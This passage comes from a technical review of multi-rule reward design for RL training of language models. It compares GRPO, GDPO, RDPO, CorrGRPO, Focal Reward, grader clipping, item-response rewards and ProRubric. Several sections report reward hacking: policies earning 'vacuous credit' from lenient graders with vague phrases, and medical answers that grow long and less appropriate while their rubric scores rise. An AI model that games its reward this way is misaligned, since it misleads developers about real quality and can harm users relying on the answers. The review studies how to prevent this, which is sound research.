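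GRPO's normalisation partly explains why a larger weight can fail. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, or all are right, only length varies within the group. The weight then cancels out, and a short response has the same advantage whether the weight is 1.0 or 0.25. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because in GDPO the weight still has an effect in such groups and the results were similar.

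Liu and colleagues attribute these results to length being the easier objective. On five mathematics benchmarks, 68.0% of the original model's answers were correct, but only 45.8% of its responses were within the limit. After GRPO training with equal weights, the figures were 68.3% and 99.1%. Length was therefore easier to improve, even though the original model met the limit less often than it answered correctly. This is probably because one general change, such as stopping earlier, shortens the responses to nearly every problem, whereas getting more answers right requires different reasoning for different problems.

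A rule's difficulty therefore depends at least on how often the policy already succeeds, which determines the variance, and on how easily training can spread a success from one prompt to others. In the running example, stating how sure the model is may spread easily, since a similar sentence would work for many prompts. A heavily weighted rule that requires finding the weakest point in a user's argument would probably be much harder to learn, even if the policy also started with a 1% success rate on it.

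### When length pays only for correct answers

Liu and colleagues then changed the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it. A wrong answer now scored 0 regardless of length, a correct long answer scored 1, and a correct short answer scored 2. The policy could no longer earn points by giving up early on a hard problem.

With both weights at 1, AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% for GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% for GDPO. Only GDPO's 57.7% is above the 55.4% from before training. Answers also got longer, with the share over the limit rising from 2.1% to 29.2% for GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% for GDPO. Across all five benchmarks, GDPO's average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4%, while GRPO's stayed at 68.3% despite its longer answers.

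The weight now had a larger effect. When Liu and colleagues reduced it from 1.0 to 0.25 in three steps, the share of AIME responses over the limit rose with GRPO from 29.2% to 38.3%, 43.8% and 51.2%. GRPO's average accuracy across the benchmarks also rose, to 70.6%. With GDPO, the first reduction caused nearly all of the change, raising the share from 12.3% to 31.9%. The next two left it at about 32% and 33%, so even with the condition, behaviour did not change steadily with the weight.

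The same condition appeared in a coding experiment with three rewards, for passing tests, staying short and running without errors. GRPO and GDPO passed almost the same share of tests, for example 65.6% each on the CodeContests benchmark. GDPO did better on the other two rewards. Of its responses, 15.8% were too long and 2.5% had errors, compared with 19.3% and 3.9% for GRPO.

### Separate normalisation in the running example

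In the running example, if only one of the eight responses meets the heavy rule, its normalised score on that rule is 2.65. Multiplying by the weight of 5 gives an advantage of 13.2, before the normalisation across the batch. Meeting a light rule that half the group meets adds 1, so meeting the heavy rule adds more than meeting all ten light rules. The gap between meeting and failing the heavy rule is now 7.6 times the gap for a light rule, compared with 5 times in the raw sum.

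With GDPO, the covariance between meeting a rule and the advantage, averaged over all groups, is about 0.13 for the heavy rule and 0.46 for a light rule. Compliance with the light rule still rises 3.6 times as fast in percentage points, compared with about seven times as fast under GRPO. GDPO also removes the ceiling on the effect of extra weight, because it applies the weights after normalising each rule. A weight of about 18 on the heavy rule would make compliance with the two rules rise equally fast at first.

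These figures are calculated, and the two drawbacks of GDPO are also inferred rather than tested by experiment. In the 92% of groups where no response meets the heavy rule, all eight scores for that rule are zero and stay zero after normalising. GDPO therefore makes existing successes count for more but doesn't produce new ones.

A larger weight also magnifies a grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 1% of the responses that fail the heavy rule. Since only 1% of responses meet the rule, about half the passes would be false, and a false pass that is the only pass in its group would earn the same 13.2 as a genuine one. Liu and colleagues' experiments were not designed to reveal this problem, because programs computed the rewards from reference answers, token counts and test results.

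### Evidence from other groups

The clearest independent support for normalising rewards separately comes from Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems without giving it the answers. One reward measured how many of the seven sampled responses gave the same final answer, and the other measured the model's confidence in the words it produced. Both had a weight of 0.5, but the confidence scores varied much more.

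When Joarder and colleagues added the rewards before normalising them, the gradient from the confidence reward was 10 to 20 times as large as the gradient from the agreement reward throughout training. When they normalised each reward first, with nothing else changed, the two gradients were of similar size. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, peaked at 73.0% with separate normalisation and 69.4% without it. By step 280 it had fallen to 67.2% with separate normalisation and 46.5% without it. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the gradient measurements show directly that equally weighted rewards can have very unequal influence. The cause here was a difference in scale, not a rarely seen behaviour.

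Two groups that compared GDPO with their own methods found smaller or inconsistent gains over GRPO. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, trained a small model on a mixture of instruction following, writing, mathematics and coding. GDPO beat GRPO on three of seven benchmarks, tied on one and lost on three. It scored higher than GRPO on IFEval, a test of instruction following (78.6 against 76.5), but lower on AIME (58.5 against 60.2).

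Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of a coding model with seven weighted rewards. GDPO's average pass rate across four benchmarks was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at three sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest. Both groups were promoting a competitor to GDPO and may have put less effort into tuning GDPO. Still, the results suggest that the benefit of separate normalisation depends on how badly matched the rewards are initially.

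### Skewed scores and correlated rules

Bai and colleagues designed RDPO to correct two weaknesses in GDPO, one of which is that a single response can dominate the update. When one response in a group meets a rule and the rest fail, its normalised score is as large in magnitude as all the others combined. RDPO sorts the responses by score and compresses large gaps between neighbours with a logarithm. It then spreads the responses over a normal distribution in proportion to the compressed gaps. In their training runs, this distributed the advantages more evenly within each group.

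This correction could backfire for a rare, heavily weighted rule. The dominant response may be the only example of the behaviour the developer wants, and distributing the advantage more evenly would reduce that response's influence.

The other weakness is double counting. If two rules usually succeed and fail together, adding their normalised scores rewards the same quality twice. RDPO makes the scores approximately uncorrelated by multiplying the score vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is a running estimate of the scores' covariance matrix. For two rules with normalised scores and a correlation of 0.8, this reduces the variance of their sum from 3.6 to 2, the same as for two independent rules. This would help when a heavy rule is added to several light rules that all measure much the same thing.

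On the small model, RDPO raised the IFEval score to 83.6, while each correction used alone gave between 81 and 82. But the model's score on a creative-writing benchmark fell from 30.1 before training to 21.5 with RDPO, compared with 24.0 with GDPO. In the full-scale run on Meituan's LongCat-Flash model, RDPO beat GRPO on the same type of writing test, 89.0 to 82.5. Bai and colleagues did not report GDPO results at that scale. The results also provide little evidence about individual rules, because RDPO treats a whole rubric as one reward and still combines the rules inside it in an ordinary weighted average.

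Hu and colleagues' CorrGRPO changes only GRPO's denominator. Both methods subtract the mean from the weighted sum, but GRPO then divides by the square root of the summed covariances between all pairs of rewards, while CorrGRPO uses the summed correlations, so the scale of the rewards no longer affects the denominator. As in GRPO, the denominator affects how much each group counts, but not the balance between rules within it.

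In the running example, a heavy success makes GRPO's denominator about 45% larger. It makes CorrGRPO's denominator only 5% larger, from about $\sqrt{10}$ to about $\sqrt{11}$. The ceiling on extra weight disappears here too, because the weights no longer affect the denominator.

Hu and colleagues report that CorrGRPO gets better overall results than GRPO in coding, tool calling and resisting malicious instructions, but not on every reward. Their largest coding model solved 24.1% of LeetCode problems with CorrGRPO and 15.8% with GRPO. However, 80.7% of its programs ran without errors with CorrGRPO, compared with 85.5% with GRPO. Running without errors had its own reward, with a weight of 0.25.

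### Moving weight to rules the policy fails

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, change the weights themselves during training. For each group they estimate how far the policy already satisfies rule $k$, as a number $P_k$ between 0 and 1 that gives the best responses more influence. They then multiply the rule's weight by

$$(1-P_k+\epsilon)^{\gamma},$$

with $\gamma$ = 2 and a small constant $\epsilon$, and rescale the weights to keep their total the same. A rule that the policy satisfies almost perfectly loses nearly all its weight, and the rules it still fails gain what is left over.

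In the running example, suppose for simplicity that $P_k$ is the average score over all responses, which is 0.01 for the heavy rule and 0.5 for each light rule. The heavy rule's weight then rises from 5 to about 9.9, two thirds of the total, and each light rule's weight falls to about 0.5. For each method, the table shows how fast a light rule gains percentage points relative to the heavy rule in the first step. The figures are calculated assuming independent rules and perfect graders.

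| Method | What it rescales | Light rule's growth relative to the heavy rule's |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Each group's total reward | About 7 times |
| Subtracting the mean only | Nothing | 5 times |
| CorrGRPO | Each group's total, ignoring the scale of the rewards | About 5 times |
| GDPO | Each rule's scores within the group | 3.6 times |
| Focal weights, subtracting the mean only | Each rule's weight, according to how far it is from being met | 1.3 times |

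Huang and colleagues also measured whether training improved the model's performance on rules it had been failing, which the other groups mostly left out. They scored rules from 0 to 10 and called a rule hard if the original model scored below 5 on it and easy if it scored above 8.5. They trained three models in two domains, general and scientific, once with fixed weights and once with Focal Reward. In all six comparisons, Focal Reward raised the pass rate on hard rules by 5 to 10 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, the rate rose from 39.2% to 47.4%. Pass rates on easy rules changed by less than one point.

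With fixed weights, the same model's average score on hard rules rose from 3.2 to 5.2, and Focal Reward brought it to 5.7. An ordinary weighted sum thus produced most of the improvement, which is evidence that easy rules don't always crowd out hard ones.

Huang and colleagues also tried calculating the adjusted weights at the start of training and then keeping them fixed. The average score on four general benchmarks was 46.0, about the same as with equal weights (46.1) and well below the 48.6 they got by updating the weights throughout training. Extra weight on the hard rules therefore helped only when they kept adjusting it as the policy progressed.

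The hard rules in this study started at average scores of about 2.5 to 3.7 out of 10. Because the models were already earning partial credit on these rules, responses in the same group could score differently, and the adjusted weights could act on those differences. A behaviour that appears in 1% of responses would be a much harder test of the adjusted weights.

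## How does the grader change the weights?

The figures so far assume graders that make no mistakes. A real grader may score responses that meet a rule only slightly higher than responses that fail it, and the weight multiplies whatever difference there is. Let $m_k$ be 1 if a response really meets rule $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call the following gap the rule's reward gain:

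$$\Delta_k=\mathbb{E}[s_k\mid m_k=1]-\mathbb{E}[s_k\mid m_k=0].$$

If a share $p_k$ of responses really meets the rule, the rule adds $w_k\Delta_k p_k$ to the average reward, plus a constant. The rule's effective weight is therefore $w_k\Delta_k$. A rule with a weight of 5 and a gap of 0.2 counts the same as one with a weight of 1 and a gap of 1.

Suppose that in the running example the grader passes 60% of the responses that state how sure the model is and 40% of those that don't. The gap is 0.2, so the heavy rule's first-step growth falls from 0.05 to 0.01. A light rule with a perfect grader now grows 25 times as fast as the heavy rule, up from five times.

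*Autorubric* (2026) gives little sign that graders are most reliable on the rules with the most weight. Two graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, applied 931 rules to the output of three research systems. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.48 for rules of weight 1, 0.57 for weight 2 and 0.53 for weight 3. Graders who agree may still be mistaken, but when two disagree on a yes-or-no rule, one of them is wrong.

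### Missed successes and false passes

For a yes-or-no grader, the gap is 1 minus the share of successes it rejects minus the share of failures it passes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that when the reward in GRPO is a single verdict, the average advantage of a good response exceeds that of a bad one by the gap divided by the standard deviation of the reward. If the gap is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if the gap is negative, it learns the opposite of what the developer wanted.

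Dividing by the standard deviation makes false passes much more harmful than misses when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the heavy rule is the only one scored, 1% of responses meet it, and groups are very large. With a perfect grader, the advantages of responses that meet the rule and those that don't differ by about 10. If the grader misses one success in ten, the difference falls to 9.5. If it instead catches every success but passes one failure in ten, the difference falls to 2.9. The gap in pass rate between the two kinds of response is 0.9 in both cases, but in the second about nine in ten passes are false, which raises the standard deviation.

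False passes also make a rule look influential when it isn't. With the 60% and 40% pass rates above, the heavy rule's points have a variance of about 6, against 2.5 for the ten light rules together. The heavy rule would then account for 71% of the reward's variance, but nearly all of that share is grading error.

### When unequal gaps change the ranking

Fan, Wu and colleagues use graders that give continuous scores. They ask a model whether a response meets a rule, and the score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A confident grader produces large scores, and its confidence varies by rule. With Mistral-7B as the grader on PointRubric, a dataset with a true label for every rule, the gaps averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

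To see how this affects rankings, Fan and colleagues compare two responses $i$ and $j$, where $i$ meets more of the $K$ equally weighted rules. The difference in reward splits exactly into three parts:

$$R_i-R_j=\underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i-S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(m_{ik}-m_{jk})}_{\text{imbalance}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}.$$

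Here $S_i$ is the number of rules that response $i$ meets and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap. The residual $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is how far the grader's score for response $i$ on rule $k$ is from its usual score for responses that meet, or fail, that rule. The base part favours the better response as long as the average gap is positive. The imbalance part compares the gaps of the rules that only $i$ meets with those of the rules that only $j$ meets.

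If three rules have gaps of 1, 1 and 4, the average gap is 2. Suppose response $i$ meets the first two rules and response $j$ meets only the third. The base part is +0.67 and the imbalance part is −1.33, so without any residual, response $j$ wins by 0.67 even though it is the worse response.

The imbalance lowers ranking accuracy on some pairs and raises it on others. Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.00% of PointRubric pairs correctly when the imbalance part was positive and 86.44% when it was negative. Scores from Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger grader, ranked 98.08% and 94.25% correctly.

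Equalising the gaps made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it. They used the true labels to shift and rescale each rule's scores so that failing responses averaged 0 and successful ones averaged 1. The share of PointRubric groups that Mistral-7B's scores ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%.

Rescaling removes the imbalance but also divides the residuals by the gap. If one rule has a gap of 10, another has a gap of 1, and the residuals on both have a spread of about 2, rescaling changes the spread to 0.2 on the first rule and leaves it at 2 on the second. The rule that the grader judges worst then contributes most of the noise. Dividing each rule's scores by their standard deviation is no safer, because it gives a score that is pure noise the same spread as an informative one.

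The same thing happens when a developer tries to make up for a poor grader with a larger weight. In the running example, a weight of 25 would bring the heavy rule's effective weight back to 5, but it would also raise the variance of the rule's points from 6 to 150, and almost all of that variance would be error.

### Clipping extreme scores

Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any one score can count. Their method, Dual-Center Clipping, pools the scores on all rules for all responses in a group, then splits them into a low and a high cluster so as to minimise the total distance between the scores and their cluster's median. It raises any score below the lower median to that median and lowers any score above the upper median to that one, before applying the weights.

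The table shows the percentage of groups ranked entirely correctly. RubricHub-6 has 16 rules per prompt and six responses per group, with labels from models rather than people.

| Treatment of scores | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.30 | 14.87 | 84.89 | 36.99 |
| Gaps equalised | 70.26 | 12.39 | 79.14 | 21.95 |
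| Rounded to yes or no | 31.41 | 2.30 | 62.83 | 17.17 |
| Clipped | 77.22 | 16.11 | 85.37 | 42.12 |

Rounding does badly partly because it leaves many ties, which count as errors when one response really meets more rules. Clipping does best throughout, but by small margins, and a better grader helped far more. In the roughly 6,000 comparisons that Fan and colleagues examined in detail, clipping corrected 74 pairs and made 35 correct pairs wrong. Of the corrected pairs, 58 had a negative imbalance. Most of the benefit comes from the upper limit. With that limit alone, 1,004 of 1,964 groups came out right, compared with 1,007 with both limits.

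The gains in training were larger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts with 31 or 32 rules each, using Qwen3.6-27B as the grader and three random seeds. On WritingBench, the model scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores, 48.5 after training on scores converted to probabilities, and 52.2 after training on clipped scores. They didn't train on plain yes-or-no verdicts, so the result doesn't show that clipping works better than the most common kind of rubric reward.

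A more basic limitation of the main tests, for a heavy rule, is that their true ranking counts how many rules a response meets, so giving one rule five times the influence of the others would be an error by definition. In one additional experiment, Fan and colleagues calculated the true ranking with PointRubric's official weights, which are 3 for hard requirements and 1 for soft ones. Across ten combinations of grader and scoring method, rewards with these weights matched that ranking better than equally weighted rewards in four cases, worse in four and equally well in two. All the differences were below two percentage points.

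So even when the developer's priorities defined the right answer, using them as weights in the sum barely helped. Weights learned from labelled examples did better than equal weights in nine of the ten cases, presumably because they could account for the grader's gaps. Many groups may have the same order under both sets of weights, which would hide some of the effect. The ratio of 3 to 1 is also milder than the 5 to 1 in the running example.

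### Credit for content that isn't there

A gap can be small because the grader gives credit for something that only resembles the required behaviour. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the rule as met.

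Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit and measured it with a deletion test. They took 1,000 responses that had received credit for a rule and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that satisfied it, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited responses and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. As a control, they removed the generic statements and kept the required content. The graders gave credit to 93.1% and 95.0% of those responses, respectively.

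The difference between the two edits gives a rough estimate of the gap, 0.11 for one grader and 0.25 for the other. At those values, a weight of 5 would effectively be only 0.6 or 1.3. The gap over all responses is probably wider, because the test started with responses the grader had already passed, which favoured cases where it was lenient.

Such errors do more damage than random ones because the policy can learn to trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives. In the running example, a response that says only that "some uncertainty remains" would gain as much from a false pass on the heavy rule as from a real one. Such vague phrases are also easier to produce than a real estimate of confidence.

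Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The training reward rose while the model's rubric score on separate test prompts fell. On the test prompts, a rule counted as met only if three stronger graders agreed that it was.

In MetaRubric, the grader gives each rule three scores, for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports that content. The lowest becomes the rule's score. Between stages of training, the method rewrites rules that are too loose, such as by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It also shifts weight towards types of rule that the policy often fails, within limits that keep essential rules weighted above optional ones.

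On the hardest HealthBench conversations, Qwen3-4B scored 10.6 for accuracy after ordinary GRPO and 13.0 with MetaRubric. Removing the evidence checks lowered the MetaRubric score by 1.2 points, and freezing both the wording and the weights lowered it by 3.2. Each figure comes from a single run. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, reached 13.3 with no change to the grading, although MetaRubric scored higher in most of the other comparisons. The deletion test therefore supports the existence of the problem more strongly than the training results support MetaRubric as the best fix.

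### Verdicts as evidence of one quality

Yazdani and colleagues drop the assigned weights from the reward altogether. They borrow item response theory from educational testing, where a student's pattern of right and wrong answers serves as evidence of a single ability. Here each response has an unknown quality $z$, and the probability that it passes rule $k$ is

$$P(s_k=1\mid z)=\Phi\big(a_k(z-b_k)\big),$$

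where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_k$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. The discrimination $a_k>0$ measures how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the rule, and it keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the most probable value of $z$ given all the verdicts and a prior centred on average quality.

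If a logistic curve replaces the normal one, responses rank in order of $\sum_k a_k s_k$, a weighted sum with each rule's discrimination $a_k$ in place of the developer's weight. The normal curve adds a bonus for passing difficult rules.

The method suits a rubric whose rules all measure the same thing, but a heavily weighted rule may be unrelated to general quality. If good and poor answers are equally likely to state how sure the model is, the verdict on that rule doesn't help estimate $z$. The best-fitting discrimination is then close to zero, so the rule has almost no effect on the reward, however important the developer considers it. A regularising term pulls discriminations towards 1, which may preserve some of the rule's influence. A rule that conflicts with the others, for example because stating doubt makes an answer less direct, violates the method's assumption that better responses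 are more likely to pass every rule.

Even with equal discriminations, the heavy rule would lose most of its priority. Suppose every $a_k$ and the prior variance equal 1, and a response of average quality passes the heavy rule 1% of the time and each light rule half the time. If a response meets five light rules, also meeting the heavy rule raises its reward by about as much as meeting one and a half more light rules, compared with five more in the original sum.

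Yazdani and colleagues checked whether one quality is enough and found that it explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. This supports the model for their datasets, but the check can't detect a neglected, heavily weighted rule, because a rule that is independent of the others has no dependence to explain.

Graders can also make rules look more closely related than they are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this halo effect, in which a good impression on one trait raises the scores on others, in essay scoring. After adjusting for differences in overall quality, the correlation between trait scores averaged 0.26 across language-model graders, while trained human raters on one set of essays showed almost none. A grader with a halo effect gives some of the heavy rule's points to responses for doing well on the light rules.

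Although the item-response reward ignores the rubric weights, Qwen3.5-4B trained with it earned an average of 75.5% of the available rubric points over four datasets, counted with the original weights, against 73.8% with ordinary GRPO. On medical and science prompts, it also raised pass rates by 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points in seven of eight difficulty bands, including all the harder ones. For two other models, the average share of rules met was almost the same with both rewards. Each condition had only one training run. The method can evidently help with difficult rules, at least when meeting them tends to accompany general quality.

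Yazdani and colleagues can cut the number of verdicts by about half by grading only the rules most informative about $z$, but this can leave a heavy rule unchecked. With the equal discriminations above, a verdict on the heavy rule gives about a ninth as much information about an average response as a verdict on a light rule. If the grader checked only five of the eleven rules, it would never check the heavy one.

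Yazdani and colleagues suggest several quality scores for rubrics whose rules involve trade-offs. For safety-critical requests, *CalibratedRubric* (2026) instead proposes minimising the chance that a violation passes undetected, with each violation weighted by the loss it would cause. This would bring the developer's priorities back into the calculation, but so far it is only a specification and has not been tested in experiments.

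## Can minor rules make up for a missed major one?

Even with a perfect grader, a weighted sum can favour the wrong response. In the running example, a response scores 10 if it meets all ten light rules but breaks the heavy one by not stating how sure the model is. A response that meets the heavy rule and four light ones scores 9. Points from minor rules have made up for failure on the major one, an effect known as compensation.

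Compensation does little harm when the rules are independent. A response that states its confidence is then as likely as any other to meet the light rules, so stating it raises the expected score by 5. Compensation does more harm when meeting the heavy rule makes the light ones harder to meet. In the extreme case, a response that meets the heavy rule fails all ten light ones and scores 5, which is also the average score of responses that fail the heavy rule. The covariance between meeting the heavy rule and the reward is then zero, so a small first update doesn't make the behaviour more common. As the policy improves on the light rules, that average rises above 5 and training starts to make the behaviour less common.

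The optimum changes too. With independent rules and $\beta$ = 1, the share of responses with the heavily weighted behaviour rose from 1% to 60%. In the extreme case, it falls from 1% to about 0.3%, even though the rule's weight is still 5. Before rescaling, the probability of responses with the behaviour grows by a factor of $e^5\approx 148$, but the probability of the other responses grows by an average factor of $((1+e)/2)^{10}\approx 493$.

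Most real conflicts are milder. They are often over space and attention. A long answer can meet dozens of minor rules but bury the one piece of advice that matters.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this problem in detail by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with rubrics of roughly 30 rules each. The reward was a weighted sum divided by the total positive weight. The researchers used GRPO with groups of eight for 300 steps, without a drift penalty, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

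The researchers then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the benchmark's detailed rubrics, which resemble the ones used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept these criteria out of training.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, which on its own would suggest that training had worked, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell by more than half in the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5.

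The 4B model's answers had grown from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One criterion rules out a referral so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care. Two judge models also compared answers without a rubric. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94% of the time.

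In a repeat of the experiment with regular checkpoints, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8.

### Testing the reward before training

The researchers also looked for the cause without training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases in several ways and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. The table compares the weighted sum with two alternatives. The first sorts the same rules, word for word, into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every rule in it. The second, the researchers' own method, ProRubric, also rewrites the groups.

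| Edit | Weighted sum | Same rules in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing alone changes the reward by about a point, so differences of that size mean little. Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice therefore barely lowered the reward, while naming one more item raised it by seven points. An answer that did both would probably score higher than the original.

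*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains the incentive by how hard each rule is to meet. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water can earn the same number of points, but the model can produce the reminder nearly every time and often gets the decision wrong. The easy points are therefore the more reliable way to raise the expected reward. This argument is about what the reward favours, and it doesn't prove that training will lead the model to rely on the easy points.

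Grouping removed the gain from naming an item, but deleting the key advice still lowered the score only slightly, by 2.2 points even under ProRubric. The untrained answers may often have failed the relevant group already, leaving no credit for the deletion to remove.

### Ruling out other causes

Several other things could have lowered appropriateness, so the researchers varied them one at a time. The table shows the averages for the 4B model.

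| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical rules three times as heavy | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, drift penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Weighted sum, drift penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same rules in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same rules, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
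| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| ProRubric, drift penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 |

Length alone doesn't explain the fall. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter and raised appropriateness by only about a point.

The result for weights is the most relevant to dilution. The researchers tripled the weight of the critical rules, which made up 13.5% of all rules, set the weights of formatting and duplicate rules to zero, and added a small penalty for unnecessary tests. If all the weights had started equal, the critical rules would now have had about 38% of the positive weight. Appropriateness was still only 25.3 with these weights.

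A strong drift penalty of 0.04 restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by preventing change, and coverage was less than two points above the untrained model's. ProRubric combined better with a moderate penalty. At 0.01, it kept appropriateness at 48.0 and raised coverage to 30.5, arguably the best compromise in the table. ProRubric's lead over the weighted sum passed the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a penalty of 0.005 but narrowly missed the one for 0.04.

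The ranking of eleven models changed little when GPT-5.6-luna evaluated the answers instead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (rank correlation 0.84), though GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores throughout. With an evaluator from the same family as the training grader, the measured loss was 8.2 points instead of 28.1. Doubao-mini supplied the training rewards, so these checks don't show what would happen with a stricter grader during training.

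The training data wasn't the problem either. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. The examples were released with the medical dataset and its companion sets, and each was the best of six responses by rubric score. Fine-tuning on them raised appropriateness to 66.3, far above ProRubric's 36.8, with about the same coverage. But the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, while ProRubric lost almost nothing. Choosing examples by rubric score was evidently much safer than optimising a sum of those scores for 300 steps.

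### Giving credit to groups of rules

ProRubric divides a rubric into two to five groups. Let $I_g$ be the set of rules in group $g$, and let $W_g$ be the sum of their weights. With each $s_k$ equal to 0 or 1, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_g W_g\prod_{k\in I_g}s_k}{\sum_g W_g}.$$

The product is 1 only if the response meets every rule in the group. For rules against a behaviour, $s_k$ is 1 when the response avoids it. In practice, a language model writes a short description of each group before training, and the grader gives one verdict per description. Every description ends with a failure clause, which states a condition under which the group scores 0 whatever else the response contains.

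One rubric in the study, for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 rules with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turns them into four groups, for recognising the emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the tests to expect and communicating clearly. The emergency group is worth 59 points. A response earns none of them if it fails to recommend urgent care, so a clear explanation of whiplash no longer earns points within that group. But a response that does recommend urgent care also earns none of them if it omits that the user shouldn't eat or drink. Grouping can therefore make a response lose the points for a major rule it met because it missed a minor one.

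Grouping rules can also slow the learning of a rare rule. If rules are independent, the expected reward rises with the success rate of rule $k$ at a rate of $W_g$ times the probability that a response meets all the other rules in the group, leaving out the division by total weight. Suppose the heavy rule in the running example shares a 7-point group with two light rules, and a response meets both light rules a quarter of the time. The heavy rule's first-step growth is then 0.0099 × 7 × 0.25, or about 0.017, a third of its growth in the plain sum. The two light rules slow down even more, from 0.25 to about 0.009, while the other eight grow at the same rate as before.

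In the medical experiment, grouping the original rules without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the grader read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered 38%, the same as ProRubric. Both results held for the 8B model, where the single-score method reached 47.6 and ProRubric 45.8. A version of ProRubric with four levels of credit per group scored 36.3, so the all-or-nothing verdict wasn't essential. None of the successful variants scores each rule separately and adds up the results.

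All of these variants still ended well below the untrained model's 54.1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss to ProRubric still adding up its groups, which lets a response make up for one group with another. That explanation is doubtful, because the single-group version has nothing to add up and its appropriateness was still 36.9. The grader may have traded one merit against another in reaching its single verdict, but some of the loss probably comes from the rules themselves, which require a great deal of material in every answer.

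In another experiment that supports this view, the researchers added one rule to every rubric, requiring the response to answer what the user asked, stay within scope and suit the user. With an ordinary weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as with grouping. ProRubric with the extra rule reached 43.1. The new rule closely resembles the physician criteria, so some improvement was to be expected. Still, the result fits the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues proposed earlier in 2026 for the same kind of reversal, that the rubrics left out important failures.

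The extra rule also shows when a heavy weight is effective in a sum. It carried between about a sixth and a third of the total weight. The training grader judged that 46% of the untrained model's answers already met it, so the variance of its score was close to the maximum.

### Weaker effects outside medicine

The researchers trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing. To compare the domains, they scored responses on four general criteria: dealing with the main request first, adapting to the user's situation, leaving out needless material and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change in points from the untrained model.

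| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

On writing tasks, the weighted sum made responses better, and the researchers don't know why. In dialogue, both judge models chose the trained model's answers overall, even though it scored lower. On science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always chose the trained model's answers, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 90% of decided pairs.

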